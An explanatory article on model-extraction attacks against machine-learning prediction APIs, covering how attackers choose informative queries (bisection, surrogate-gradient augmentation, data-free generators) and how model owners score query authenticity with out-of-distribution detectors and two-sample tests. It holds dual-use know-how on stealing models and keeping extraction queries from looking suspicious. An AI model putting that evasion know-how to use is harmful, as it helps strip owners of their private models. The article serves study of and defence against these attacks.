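# How model-extraction queries trade authenticity against informativeness

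## What is model extraction, and why does it matter what the queries look like?

Model extraction, or model stealing, is an attack on a machine learning model whose owner keeps its inner workings secret. The attacker sends inputs to this model, called the victim model, collects the answers and trains a copy, called the surrogate, on them. Typically, a company trains a classifier on private data, keeps it on its own servers and sells predictions through an API, an interface that takes an input from a customer's program and returns an output. Customers never see the model's parameters, but every answer reveals something about how the model behaves, and the company can't withhold answers without ending the service.

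The attacker chooses which queries to send. Some reveal far more about the victim model than others, but the most informative are often ones no customer would send, so an owner who watches the traffic may notice them. Much of the research on extraction, and on defences against it, concerns this trade-off between informative queries and realistic ones.

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues gave the attack its present form in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber found a precursor from 2005 in their survey of more than 100 papers, *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2023), but most of the work dates from 2016 onward. Tramèr and colleagues trained models in their own accounts at Amazon and BigML, two companies that hosted models for customers, and extracted them through the ordinary prediction interface. Copying a handwritten-digit classifier on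 Amazon took 650 queries and 70 seconds. A decision tree on BigML took 4,013 queries and about 35 minutes. Both copies matched their originals on every input the researchers tested.

The simplest of these attacks solves a system of linear equations. A logistic regression with two classes multiplies each of an input's *d* features by a weight, adds a constant, and converts the total into a probability between 0 and 1. An attacker who sees the exact probability can reverse the conversion to get one linear equation in *d* + 1 unknowns, which are the weights and the constant. If the equations are independent, *d* + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them. Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average across the datasets they tried, which would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices at the time.

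Those queries could be random vectors, because the algebra works equally well whether or not the inputs resemble a customer's data. Against large neural networks, though, attackers usually have to train the surrogate on the victim's answers, so the choice of inputs matters a great deal.

### The extraction loop

Take a classifier that sorts photographs of road signs into 43 classes. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, set out a general procedure for copying such a model:

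1. The attacker gathers some seed inputs, perhaps a few real photographs of each sign, perhaps only random pixels.
2. The attacker sends them to the victim and records the answers.
3. The attacker picks an architecture and training settings for the surrogate and trains it on these pairs of inputs and answers.
4. Using the half-trained surrogate as a guide, the attacker makes new inputs, sends them, adds the answers to the pile and trains again.

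The last step repeats until the attacker exhausts the query budget, which is the number of queries the attacker can afford or the owner allows. The new inputs in step 4 are synthetic queries, meaning that an algorithm generates them and they are not real photographs. In one early attack that Juuti and colleagues describe, each round doubles the pile of inputs by adding one altered version of every input, so a hundred seeds become 6,400 inputs after six rounds. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* that the loop is efficient because earlier answers help the attacker design better queries.

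Some attacks send all their queries before training begins. In Knockoff Nets (Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz, 2019), the attacker can collect a large set of photographs, send them all to the target model, and train the copy once on the answers.

How much an attacker learns from each query depends partly on what the owner lets the API return. Some APIs return only a label ("speed limit 30"), while others return a probability for every class. In *Extraction of Complex DNN Models*, Atli, Szyller and colleagues (2019) ran the Knockoff Nets attack under both conditions. When the copy was trained on labels alone, its accuracy fell from 54.8% to 18.0% for a victim model that classifies 200 bird species, but only from 92.4% to 91.6% for one that classifies 43 road signs. They attribute the difference to the number of classes, because a label alone leaves out more information when there are more classes.

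Attackers have reasons to keep the number of queries low even when the victim would answer more. Queries cost money, and a long run of them is easier to notice. An attacker who uses real photographs also has to find them. The query budgets in published papers are a poor guide to how many queries an attack needs. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) reviewed 47 papers on copying image classifiers and recorded the largest number of queries each had used, but warned that a surrogate may stop improving well before that point.

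### What the attacker wants from the copy

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) separates two motives for extraction, theft and reconnaissance. A thief wants to stop paying for predictions and so needs a surrogate that does the task well. A surrogate that correctly reads a sign the victim misreads is even better for this purpose. An attacker doing reconnaissance is preparing a further attack on the victim and needs a surrogate that behaves as the victim does, including its mistakes. Agreement, which many papers call fidelity, measures this as the share of test inputs on which the two models give the same answer. The strictest version of this goal is functional equivalence, where the two models agree on every possible input.

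When the victim makes mistakes, a more accurate surrogate may agree with it less. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates this with a straight line drawn through a field of crosses and dots. The line is the victim's decision boundary, where its answer changes from one class to the other, and it leaves four points on the wrong side. A surrogate with a slightly different line that misplaces the same four points agrees with the victim on all the data, so the scout would prefer it. The thief would prefer a surrogate whose line sorts every point correctly, which is more accurate but disagrees with the victim on those four points.

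A common use for a faithful copy is to make adversarial examples, inputs with small alterations that cause a model to misclassify them. These are much easier to craft when the attacker can read the model's parameters, so the attacker crafts them on the surrogate and hopes that they also fool the victim. Researchers call this transferability, and it is the least standardised of the usual measures of success. Oliynyk and colleagues found that the largest permitted alteration ranged from 0.01 to 0.90 across 12 papers that reported transferability. Larger alterations generally transfer more easily, so a high score may reflect a large permitted alteration more than a good copy.

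The goal of an extraction determines which inputs the surrogate has to perform well on, and therefore which queries are worth sending. Tramèr and colleagues measured error in two ways, once on inputs distributed like the training data and once on points drawn uniformly from the whole input space. An experiment by Jagielski and colleagues on small pictures of clothing gives an idea of how much the two measures can differ. They repeated the same extraction with the same victim's answers, varying only the random choices in training. Agreement was 93.4% on ordinary test pictures, 67.1% on adversarial examples and 60.2% on random noise.

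This matters little to a thief, because paying customers don't send noise. An attacker who wants working adversarial examples has a bigger problem, because the surrogate matches the victim far less often on adversarial examples than on ordinary pictures. That attacker has a reason to query inputs that ordinary users never send, particularly those close to the decision boundary. The two attackers differ in degree, since a thief with a small query budget also gains from querying inputs on which the surrogate is unsure.

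### Where the queries come from

The attacker's most obvious difficulty is that the victim's training data are private. Juuti and colleagues observed in 2018 that earlier extraction attacks had assumed that the attacker lacked a large set of natural inputs. Such an attacker has to invent queries.

Having the victim's training data can nearly remove the tension between asking useful questions and asking normal ones. Jagielski and colleagues gave their attacker the victim's training pictures of house numbers, without the labels, and let it ask for only 250 labels. With a training method that also learns from unlabelled pictures, the surrogate reached 95.8% accuracy, against the victim's 97.4%. Ordinary training on 4,000 labels reached 94.3%. All 250 queries were real pictures of house numbers, so a filter that looks for strange inputs would have found none.

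Researchers disagree about how many real attackers can get data from the target model's domain. Atli and colleagues argue that search engines, public datasets and data vendors can supply unlabelled data for any domain, so a defence should not rely on the attacker lacking it. That seems right for road signs, which anyone can photograph, but much less obvious for hospital scans or bank transactions. However, the 47 papers that Oliynyk and colleagues reviewed focus mostly on attackers with little knowledge. The least studied case is the attacker who holds data from the right field but a different source, which Oliynyk and colleagues suspect may be the most practical case.

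An attacker with no pictures of road signs can also query the victim with pictures of other things. Atli and colleagues trained a road-sign classifier that scored 98.1%, then queried it with 100,000 pictures from ImageNet, a general collection with no categories for any of the 43 signs. The surrogate trained on its answers scored 94.8%. A classifier with 43 possible answers has to give one of them (or a spread of probabilities over them) even for a photograph of a dog. Although that answer doesn't identify a real sign, it is quite useful as a sample of how the victim divides up the space of images.

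However, both models in that experiment started from networks already trained on ImageNet. When the victim was instead a small network trained from scratch, with 91.5% accuracy, the same attack produced a copy that scored 54.5%.

### Authentic compared with what?

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same population as a stated reference set, and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it does not. If the reference set is the road-sign training photographs, another road-sign photograph taken in the same way is in-distribution and the dog is OOD. Owners look for OOD queries because they indicate an attacker who lacks the right data. Atli and colleagues put a filter based on this idea in front of the road-sign model. It caught 99% of the ImageNet queries and let through 99% of the genuine signs.

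The remaining 1% of genuine signs is the filter's false positive rate, the share of innocent cases that a detector flags. Wrongly flagging one photograph in a hundred may be tolerable. But if the owner suspended an account at its first flag, and the errors were independent, about 63% of honest customers would lose their accounts within a hundred queries.

So a query has two demands on it. It should be informative, meaning that its answer improves the surrogate, and it should be authentic, meaning that the owner finds it hard to tell apart from the reference data. The two are separate properties, and a strange query is not informative merely because it is strange. When Atli and colleagues used retina scans as the queries against their other victims, the copies scored between 3.9% and 41.9%. Even with ImageNet pictures, few queries drew the answer "horse" from a victim that sorted animals and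 vehicles, and on horses the copy managed 79% where the victim had 96%. Nor does authenticity make a query useful. A thousand near-identical photographs of one stop sign would each pass the filter and teach the surrogate next to nothing after the first few. (Taken together they would also look odd, which is why some detectors judge a customer's whole sequence of queries.)

Authenticity also depends on the choice of reference set, which the literature defines loosely. Oliynyk and colleagues found that some researchers use "original data" to mean the exact set on which the owner trained the victim, while others use it for anything from the same distribution. Neither is the same as what customers send. Atli and colleagues assumed that legitimate customers would send pictures like those in the benchmark's test set. This is convenient but probably generous, because real users of a road-sign service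 would also send signs under snow, foreign signs, shop logos and photos partly blocked by a thumb. A filter based only on the training photographs might flag many of these, in which case the 1% figure would hold only for the benchmark.

The breadth of the victim's task also matters, because a photograph of a dog is an ordinary query for a model that classifies many everyday things. The same filter did little better than chance on a classifier of 256 everyday categories, 42% of which also appear in ImageNet. It caught 63% of the attack queries and let through only 56% of the legitimate ones.

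## Why do the most informative queries tend to look unnatural?

Suppose a lender's model uses only a credit score between 0 and 1, and approves every applicant who scores above a secret threshold. Ordinary applicants' scores are spread evenly across that range. An attacker wants to find the threshold to within 0.001.

The quickest way to find the threshold is bisection. The attacker first asks about 0.5. If the model approves, the threshold must lie below 0.5 and the next query is 0.25; if it refuses, the next query is 0.75. Each answer halves the interval that can still contain the threshold, so after ten queries the interval is 1/1024 wide, just under 0.001. If the attacker sends random scores instead, the threshold lies between the highest refused score and the lowest approved one, and after *n* queries that gap averages about 2/*n*. Shrinking the average gap to 0.001 takes about 2,000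 queries.

Random queries are slow because the attacker could have predicted most of the answers. Once the attacker knows the threshold lies between 0.50 and 0.51, approval at 0.9 is certain, and only one random query in a hundred lands where the answer is still in doubt. Bisection puts every query in that range. Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, give the general rule that reaching an error of ε takes roughly 1/ε random queries or roughly log(1/ε) bisection queries. Halving the error therefore doubles the number of random queries needed but adds only one bisection query.

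However, bisection leaves a pattern. The first query can be as far as 1/2 from the threshold, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and from the fourth onward every query lies within 1/16 of it. That band covers an eighth of the range (unless the threshold is close to 0 or 1), so it holds an eighth of ordinary traffic. The chance that seven independent applicants in a row fall inside it is (1/8)^7, or about 1 in 2 million. The owner knows where the threshold is and could notice this, but only by looking at the sequence, since plenty of real applicants have a score of 0.617. Even the sequence might be innocent, because a refused applicant who resubmits slightly better figures until the model approves would produce a similar one.

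### Searching along a line

With more than one feature, the individual queries begin to look strange too. A linear classifier, such as logistic regression, adds a constant to a weighted sum of the features and outputs "positive" if the total is above zero, so its decision boundary is where the total equals zero. An attack by Lowd and Meek, which Tramèr and colleagues tested, starts with one input classified as positive and one classified as negative, then repeatedly bisects the line segment between them to find the boundary. Each boundary point gives one equation in the weights and the constant, and enough of these equations determine the classifier.

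The attack needs only labels, but on the models that Tramèr and colleagues trained, it took about 2,050 queries on average, around 50 times as many as solving for the weights from exact probabilities. They also trained a surrogate in rounds, each time querying points where it was least certain. With 827 queries on average, the surrogate matched the victim on more than 99% of tested inputs. Both methods concentrate their queries near a boundary, and for the same number of queries, retraining on such points clearly beat retraining on uniformly random ones.

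Informative queries look less natural when the inputs are pictures of handwritten digits instead of credit scores. Halfway between a 5 and a 7 is a picture in which every pixel is the average of the two, so both digits show faintly, one on top of the other. Bisection closes in on the blend where the victim's answer flips, and nobody writes a digit like that. In the lending example, scores near the threshold were as common as any others, but people write 5s and 7s and very little in between, so a good classifier's boundary runs mostly through regions with no real digits. Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995) built a theory of learning around the same observation in *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*. In their model, answers near the boundary may be wrong, and the examples one typically sees do not come from there.

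This problem appeared in early research on neural networks. *Constructing Hidden Units using Examples and Queries*, by Baum and Lang, describes an attempt to rebuild a small network from its answers. Each hidden unit divided the input space with a plane. If the network gave two examples different answers, at least one plane had to cross the line between them, and each query at a midpoint halved the section of the line where a crossing could be. When a computer supplied the answers, learning one network with 200 inputs and 30 hidden units to 99% accuracy took an hour and a half. Ordinary training had run for 150 hours and still fit only 90% of its training data.

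In 1992 the same two researchers tried the approach on handwriting, with people answering the queries, and it failed. Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues (1997), in *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries*, describe a typical query as a random-looking blur midway between a 5 and a 7, about which people gave very inconsistent answers. Settles (2009) reports in *Active Learning Literature Survey* that many of the pictures contained no recognisable symbol.

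A deployed classifier labels the blur as readily as it labels a dog among road signs, and it normally gives the same answer each time, so the method that failed with people works for extraction. The people's confusion should interest a model's owner because it means that someone looking at the queries could have seen that something was wrong.

### Following the surrogate's gradient

Line search finds the victim model's decision boundary by querying the victim repeatedly. An attacker who already has a partly trained surrogate can use the surrogate to choose where to query, as Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) did for neural networks in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*.

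An attacker cannot query every possible input. If an input has *M* components and each can take *K* values, there are *K*^*M* possible inputs. For a 28 by 28 pixel greyscale image with 256 shades, that number has 1,889 digits. The researchers tried random noise as queries, but surrogates trained on the answers learned nothing. They thought this was probably because noise doesn't resemble the inputs the victim was built for. Their attack therefore starts with a few real examples, such as ten pictures of each digit, and alters them.

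The alterations follow the surrogate's Jacobian, a table of how quickly each output changes as each input component changes. For every pixel, the attacker looks up whether brightening it would raise or lower the surrogate's score for the label the victim gave, then shifts the pixel by a fixed amount in the direction the method prescribes. The reasoning is that the surrogate needs more examples to match the victim's behaviour where the output changes quickly. Papernot and colleagues designed the method to make the surrogate's boundary resemble the victim's, rather than to maximise accuracy, so that adversarial examples made on one would work on the other. When they tried this on a model hosted by MetaMind, a company that offered deep learning through an API, the victim misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples.

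Juuti and colleagues point out that these queries are themselves adversarial examples against the surrogate, because the calculation is the same as in a standard way of making them, the fast gradient sign method. (Strictly, that holds for the version they describe, which pushes the picture away from its current label. The formula that Papernot and colleagues printed steps the opposite way along the same line.)

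This method is something of a compromise. Its seeds are real, so a person can probably still read the altered digit, which would look like the original with a grain over it. But the grain is unlike anything a scanner or camera adds. According to Juuti and colleagues, each pixel moves by a tenth of the full range of brightness. If no pixel is clipped at the end of that range, every new 28-by-28 picture is exactly 2.8 away from the picture it came from. Real users' pictures are not so evenly spaced, and PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues built, looks for irregularities in how a client's queries are distributed. The grain also builds up, because each round alters the previous rounds' pictures along with the seeds. By the sixth round, some pictures have six layers of it.

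### Generators that chase disagreement

What if the attacker has no real pictures at all? Truong, Walls and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Model Extraction*, train a second neural network, called a generator, to invent the queries. It takes a list of random numbers *z* and turns it into a picture *G*(*z*). The attacker sends the picture to the victim *V*, runs it through the surrogate *S*, and measures how far apart the two answers are with a loss *L*. Training then pursues this objective:

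min over *S*, max over *G*, of the average over *z* of *L*( *V*(*G*(*z*)), *S*(*G*(*z*)) )

The attacker alternates between two steps. The first adjusts the generator to increase the loss, so that it produces pictures on which the victim and surrogate disagree. The second adjusts the surrogate to reduce the loss, so that it matches the victim on those pictures. Once the surrogate has learned a batch, those pictures no longer produce much loss, so the generator has to produce different ones on which the two models still disagree.

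The objective doesn't reward realism, because it depends on a picture only through the two models' answers. In the version that Truong and colleagues settled on, *L* is the sum, over all classes, of the absolute differences between the two models' raw scores. If a photograph of a frog and a patch of coloured static lead to the same pair of answers, *L* is the same for both, and if the static leads to slightly more disagreement, training favours the static. Nearly all possible pictures are some kind of static, so a search that ignores realism is unlikely to produce a recognisable photograph.

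The method borrows its structure from generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic pictures because the generator is trained to fool a second network that learns to tell real data from fakes. Truong and colleagues replaced this second network with the victim and the surrogate together, which removed the reward for realism. Computing a penalty for unrealistic pictures would require realistic data for comparison, which the attack assumes the attacker doesn't have.

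Improving the generator produces more odd queries. The attacker needs to know how the loss would change if a picture changed slightly, which depends on the victim's hidden parameters. Truong and colleagues estimate this by nudging the picture in random directions and querying the victim again, so the victim also receives near-duplicates of the strange pictures.

This approach takes millions of queries. For a victim trained on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the surrogate reached 99% of the victim's accuracy after 2 million queries. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, it reached 92% after 20 million. Those 20 million queries would cost $2,000 at the rate Tramèr and colleagues paid Amazon, a hundredth of a cent per prediction, which isn't prohibitive for a valuable model. But an account that sends 20 million images of nothing recognizable is conspicuous.

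In *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation towards Data-free Model Stealing in Hard Label Setting*, Pei, Lyu and colleagues (2024) try to use fewer queries against victims that return only a label. They attribute the wasted queries in some earlier attacks to generators that produced images the surrogate already classified with confidence. The victim usually gave those images the same labels, so the surrogate learned little from them.

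They address this by pushing the queries onto the surrogate's decision boundary. One term of the generator's loss is the variance of the surrogate's scores across the classes, which is smallest when every class has the same score. On its own, that term would gather all the pictures at the point where the classes meet, so a second term spreads them out by penalising similar pictures. The remaining term ties each picture to an assigned label, but only through the surrogate's classification. Again, no term compares the pictures with real ones.

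On handwritten digits, the attack reached 78% agreement, corrected for chance, with 5,000 queries, while the best rival reached 66% with 20,000. Harder tasks remained difficult, and 30,000 queries on CIFAR-10 gave only 39%. For the model's owner, fewer queries are harder to notice, but each one stands out more because the attacker has deliberately chosen a picture that looks like no class in particular.

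### Making queries and choosing them

Machine learning researchers have studied the attacker's problem for decades under the name of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses which examples to have labelled. Its usual purpose is the harmless one of reducing how many labels the algorithm needs, because labels from experts are expensive.

Settles distinguishes two broad ways to choose queries. In query synthesis, the learner makes up any input it likes. In selection, it chooses from real inputs, either deciding on each one as it arrives or ranking a large pool and taking the best. Researchers proposed selection partly to avoid the problem Baum and Lang had with synthesized images of digits, which could be too blurred for a person to label.

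Synthesis works well when a machine answers the queries. Settles describes a "robot scientist" that designed its own yeast experiments and ran them with a laboratory robot. Its materials cost a hundredth as much as those for randomly generated experiments. Chandrasekaran and colleagues argue that synthesis also suits model extraction, because the victim will answer any input an attacker sends, even one with zero probability of appearing in real data. Using synthesis algorithms from active learning, they extracted most linear classifiers with about nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's prices, even though the victim returned only labels.

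But selecting existing examples can also be very informative, so useful queries don't have to look unnatural individually. In an example by Settles, 400 points form two overlapping clouds, one for each class. A classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points scored 70%. When the learner repeatedly chose the point it was least certain about, 30 points were enough to score 90%. In a test on real newsgroup posts, where the task was to separate baseball from hockey, 30 chosen posts gave 81% and 30 random posts gave 73%.

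The pool limits how many such points a learner can select, though. Settles centred his clouds four units apart, with a standard deviation of one, so only about 6% of the points, or 24 of the 400, should lie within half a unit of the line midway between them. A learner that needs a hundred points from that strip will run out, unless it synthesises its queries, in which case it can place any number of them where the answer is most in doubt. Selection doesn't completely hide the attacker either, because thirty points drawn mostly from the sparse strip between the clouds are a strange sample, like the seven credit scores, even if every point is real.

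How unnatural a synthetic query looks also depends on how it is generated. In the sentiment classification experiments in *Active Learning via Membership Query Synthesis*, a human annotator labeled synthetic text, and synthesis could outperform other active learning strategies for the annotation time spent. Blurry images should be expected when an algorithm searches raw pixels for inputs with uncertain answers and isn't limited to the kinds of input people produce, but they are not inevitable in query synthesis.

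### Learning about places no user visits

A surprising answer about a patch of static may not improve the surrogate on the inputs that matter to the attacker, even though the discussion so far has treated surprising answers as useful.

Truong and colleagues formally define the goal of extraction as matching the victim on inputs from the victim's private domain. The attacker can't sample from that domain, so they instead reduce disagreement on the generator's pictures, in the hope that the improvement carries over. Pei and colleagues note that the surrogate and the victim may agree on the synthetic pictures but still disagree on real test pictures.

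An experiment by Baum and Lang illustrates how much of a model can be irrelevant to its users. Their target was a network that decides whether a string of 200 bits contains an odd number of ones. Each of its 200 hidden units defined a plane separating strings with n ones from strings with n + 1, for a different value of n. The search found only 46 of these planes, yet the copy was 99.7% accurate on random strings. Random strings have about 100 ones, and roughly 95% of them have between 86 and 114, so a plane that separates 19 ones from 20 almost never affects an answer. Finding the other 154 planes would take more queries and improve accuracy on these inputs by at most 0.3 percentage points.

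Results with pure noise are mixed. Papernot and colleagues had no success with it, but Truong and colleagues queried the house-number victim with random inputs and obtained a surrogate that scored over 84% on real house numbers. They suspect this worked because digits are easy to recognise. The type of output may also have mattered, since their victim returned probabilities and the one Papernot and colleagues queried returned only labels.

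Whether queries about unvisited regions are wasted depends partly on the attacker's purpose. Angluin and colleagues studied learning from queries that may be answered "I don't know", and in one version the learner's final rule may give any output on those inputs. By that standard, if no person can tell whether a blur is a 5 or a 7, it doesn't matter what the copy calls it. That standard is good enough for a thief, but an attacker who wants adversarial examples still needs to know where the victim's boundary runs.

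There is also a theoretical reason why invented queries can't fully replace real data. Freund, Seung and colleagues cite a proof by Eisenberg and Rivest that constructed queries cannot reduce the number of examples needed for PAC learning, in which the learner must probably reach a low error whatever the distribution of inputs. Bisection's success with few queries doesn't contradict this, because applicants' scores in that example were known to be evenly spread. If half of all applicants scored within 0.001 of the threshold, an attacker who had located it to within 0.001 might still get up to half of the decisions wrong.

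A made-up query reveals the victim's answer at one point, but not how often users ask about similar points. Real inputs provide this information even if the attacker never sends them to the victim. It matters more for some models than for others. Truong and colleagues found that queries resembling the victim's own data were critical for copying models with complex tasks, but much less important for copying models that read house numbers.

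## How is the authenticity of a query measured?

To judge whether a query looks ordinary, a model's owner needs a reference set of ordinary inputs and a score that measures how far the query departs from that set. The owner then chooses a threshold and flags every query that scores beyond it. Most of these scores come from research on out-of-distribution detection, which usually aims to stop a model from labelling things it wasn't trained on, such as a disease missing from its data. Some scores are calculated for each query separately, while others compare a whole set of queries with the reference set.

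### Scoring one query

The cheapest scores reuse the classifier's own output. A neural network computes one raw number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. The maximum softmax probability is the largest of these. With *f_c*(*x*) for the logit of class *c*, it is

max over *c* of exp(*f_c*(*x*)) / Σ_*j* exp(*f_j*(*x*))

A low score counts as a sign that the query is strange. The score is old and simple, but Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) found in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that it is still competitive with more elaborate ones.

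One weakness is that softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Logits of 12, 4 and 4 give a maximum probability of 99.9%, and so do logits of 8, 0 and 0. The energy score keeps the overall size:

*E*(*x*) = −*T* log Σ_*c* exp(*f_c*(*x*)/*T*)

With the constant *T* set to 1, the energies of these two inputs are about −12 and −8, and the input with the lower energy counts as more ordinary. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. The classifier was almost equally confident about a CIFAR-10 picture (1.0) and a picture of a house number (0.99), but their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

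Both scores measure the classifier's confidence in a label, which Li and colleagues argue is the wrong quantity. A network trained only to separate cars from trucks may label a dog as a truck with high confidence. An ordinary photograph can also produce low confidence, for instance because it shows two objects. In their comparison of ImageNet pictures that fit several labels with pictures of unfamiliar classes, these scores reached an AUROC of only about 0.6. AUROC is the chance that a score ranks a random strange input as stranger than a random ordinary one, so guessing gives 0.5. In model extraction, flagging queries with a low maximum probability will catch some that lie on the victim's decision boundary, but it will also flag a customer's photograph of a road sign half hidden by a branch.

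The Mahalanobis distance uses the network's features instead, the list of numbers *h*(*x*) that its second-to-last layer computes. The owner works out the average features μ_*c* of each class in the training data and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how the features vary around those averages. The score is

min over *c* of (*h*(*x*) − μ_*c*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*h*(*x*) − μ_*c*)

The covariance gives more weight to deviations from the average in directions where ordinary inputs vary little. If the features of stop signs have a standard deviation of 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a query one unit from the average scores 1 if it deviates in the first direction and 100 if it deviates in the second.

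Training doesn't push a network to learn features that its task doesn't need. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then used the Mahalanobis distance to detect dogs. The AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of cats and dogs overlapped.

A different approach is to fit a generative model to the reference data and compute the likelihood *p*(*x*) it assigns to a query. For text, the usual version is perplexity, which for words *w*₁ to *w_n* is

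exp( −(1/*n*) Σ_*i* log *p*(*w_i* | the words before it) )

A perplexity of 20 means the model was, on average, as uncertain about each word as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words.

Flagging only queries with low likelihood can miss strange inputs, because some of them have a high likelihood. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, discuss a model trained on CIFAR-10 that assigns a higher likelihood to pictures of house numbers than to its own training pictures. They suspect this happens because the inputs with the highest likelihood can differ from typical samples. A normal distribution in *d* dimensions is densest at its mean, yet nearly all its samples lie about √*d* standard deviations away, or about 55 for the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture. If the mean is a plain grey picture,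 that picture has the highest density, but random sampling will almost never produce it. Similarly, a page of text that repeats one phrase can have a very low perplexity. An owner should therefore be suspicious of queries with unusually high likelihood as well as unusually low likelihood.

A more basic problem is that likelihood measures only how rarely customers send a query, while the probability that the query comes from an attacker also depends on how often attackers send such queries. Li and colleagues illustrate this with ordinary data from a normal distribution centred on 0 and strange data from one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. Likelihood ranks −2 and 2 as equally suspicious, although strange data almost never fall near −2. Given one ordinary and one strange value, it identifies the strange one about 86% of the time, while picking the larger number is right 92%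 of the time. But the owner can use the better rule only by knowing in advance on which side the attackers' queries will fall.

### How well the scores work now

No score is clearly the best in recent comparisons. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (2025), the energy score made the fewest errors on one network, MobileNetV3, and the largest raw logit made the fewest on another, Swin Transformer. *CORE* (2026) reports that scores using only the logits are the most consistent across architectures. The Mahalanobis distance can fail when the features have many dimensions, because the covariance estimate becomes unreliable.

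Researchers have proposed many repairs. *MM++* (2026) lists several for the Mahalanobis distance alone, such as rescaling every feature vector to the same length or subtracting a distance to the data as a whole. Li and colleagues doubt that such changes fix the main problem. They found that keeping only the most useful directions in feature space raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the strange data to find those directions, and directions that helped with one strange dataset hurt with others.

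The error rates are still high on hard tests. Li and colleagues tested 14 networks trained on ImageNet, with thresholds that let 95% of ordinary pictures through. On average, the logit-based scores also let through more than 60% of the unusual ones. With a language model that classifies whether one sentence follows from another, more than 90% of the examples from two other datasets passed. The error falls slowly as models get larger. Even the largest model they tried, pre-trained on internet-scale data, had an error of over 5% that no score based on its features could remove.

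Extraction may be a bigger worry for models trained on a single domain, such as medical images or industrial inspection. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) points out that detectors get worse when the training data are this narrow, and that standard benchmarks don't show this because their training pictures are so varied. A company that sells predictions from private data may well have such a model. The road-sign filter that Atli and colleagues tested did well against ImageNet pictures, but those are much easier to distinguish from a customer's road signs than an attacker's road signs would be.

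### Comparing sets of queries

Suppose the owner of a road-sign model scores each photograph only by its brightness, on a scale where ordinary photographs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A filter flags any photograph that scores below −2.58 or above 2.58, as 1% of ordinary ones do. A client then sends 100 photographs with scores spread evenly from −0.5 to 0.5.

The filter flags none of the odd client's hundred photographs. It would flag about one of an ordinary client's hundred, so by this test the odd client looks slightly more authentic. Yet only 38% of ordinary photographs fall in the same band as this client's, and the chance that 100 independent ones all do is about 2 in 10^42. Changing the filter wouldn't help much, because any rule that judges photographs one at a time and catches half of this client's would also flag at least 19% of everyone else's.

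A simple way to compare the sets is by nearest-neighbour distances. Distances from the reference photographs to the queries show a difference, because a reference photograph with brightness 2 has no query within 1.5 of it. Distances from the queries to the reference set miss this difference, because every photograph this client sent has a reference photograph very close to it. *CORE* describes a further flaw in using such distances with real features. In spaces with many dimensions, a few points become the nearest neighbours of many others, which makes strange inputs look deceptively close to the reference data.

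Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares average similarities. The owner chooses a function *k* that is large for similar inputs and small for different ones, then computes

MMD² = average *k*(*x*, *x*′) + average *k*(*y*, *y*′) − 2 × average *k*(*x*, *y*)

where *x* and *x*′ are queries and *y* and *y*′ are reference inputs. If the sets come from the same population, queries are on average as similar to reference inputs as to each other, and the result is close to zero. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, object that someone has to choose the representation by hand and that the result comes in units that are hard to interpret. It isn't obvious whether an MMD² of 0.12, which the odd client gets with *k* = exp(−(*x* − *y*)²/2), is large.

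The Fréchet distance summarises each set by its mean μ and covariance Σ:

*d*² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + trace( Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½ )

With one feature, *d*² is the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations. The odd client's photographs have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.29, so *d*² is 0.51, against about 0.015 for an honest client with 100 photographs. But the formula uses only means and covariances. If a client sends 100 photographs, half with a brightness of exactly −1 and half 1, their mean and standard deviation match ordinary traffic and the distance is zero.

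Training a classifier to separate the two sets measures authenticity most directly. Lopez-Paz and Oquab label the inputs by set, mix them, train on one part and measure accuracy on the rest. If both sets come from the same population, accuracy should be near 50%, with a standard deviation of 1/(2√*n*) for *n* held-out inputs. With 200 held-out inputs, accuracy would exceed about 56% by chance only 5% of the time. On papers from a machine learning conference, their classifier test distinguished papers on Bayesian methods from papers on deep learning in every trial, while a standard MMD test did so in 91%.

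In theory, this measure can detect any difference between the two sets. *Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) notes that an input's odds of belonging to one set rather than the other equal its likelihood ratio times a known constant, and a classifier estimates those odds. But inputs used to train the classifier can't also be used to test it, which makes the method unsuitable for small sets, according to *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022). If a classifier's true accuracy is 60%, the formula from Lopez-Paz and Oquab gives an 89% chance of detecting the difference with 200 held-out inputs. The chance is only 41% with 50 inputs, and a new client may have sent fewer than 50 queries.

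Likelihood also works better on batches of queries than on single ones. Nalisnick and colleagues average −log *p*(*x*) over a batch and flag it if the result is too far above or below the average for the training data. They show that the test can fail when everything typical of the strange data is also typical of the ordinary data. It could fail this way on the odd client if the owner chose a model in which mid-brightness photographs were typical.

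### Realism and coverage

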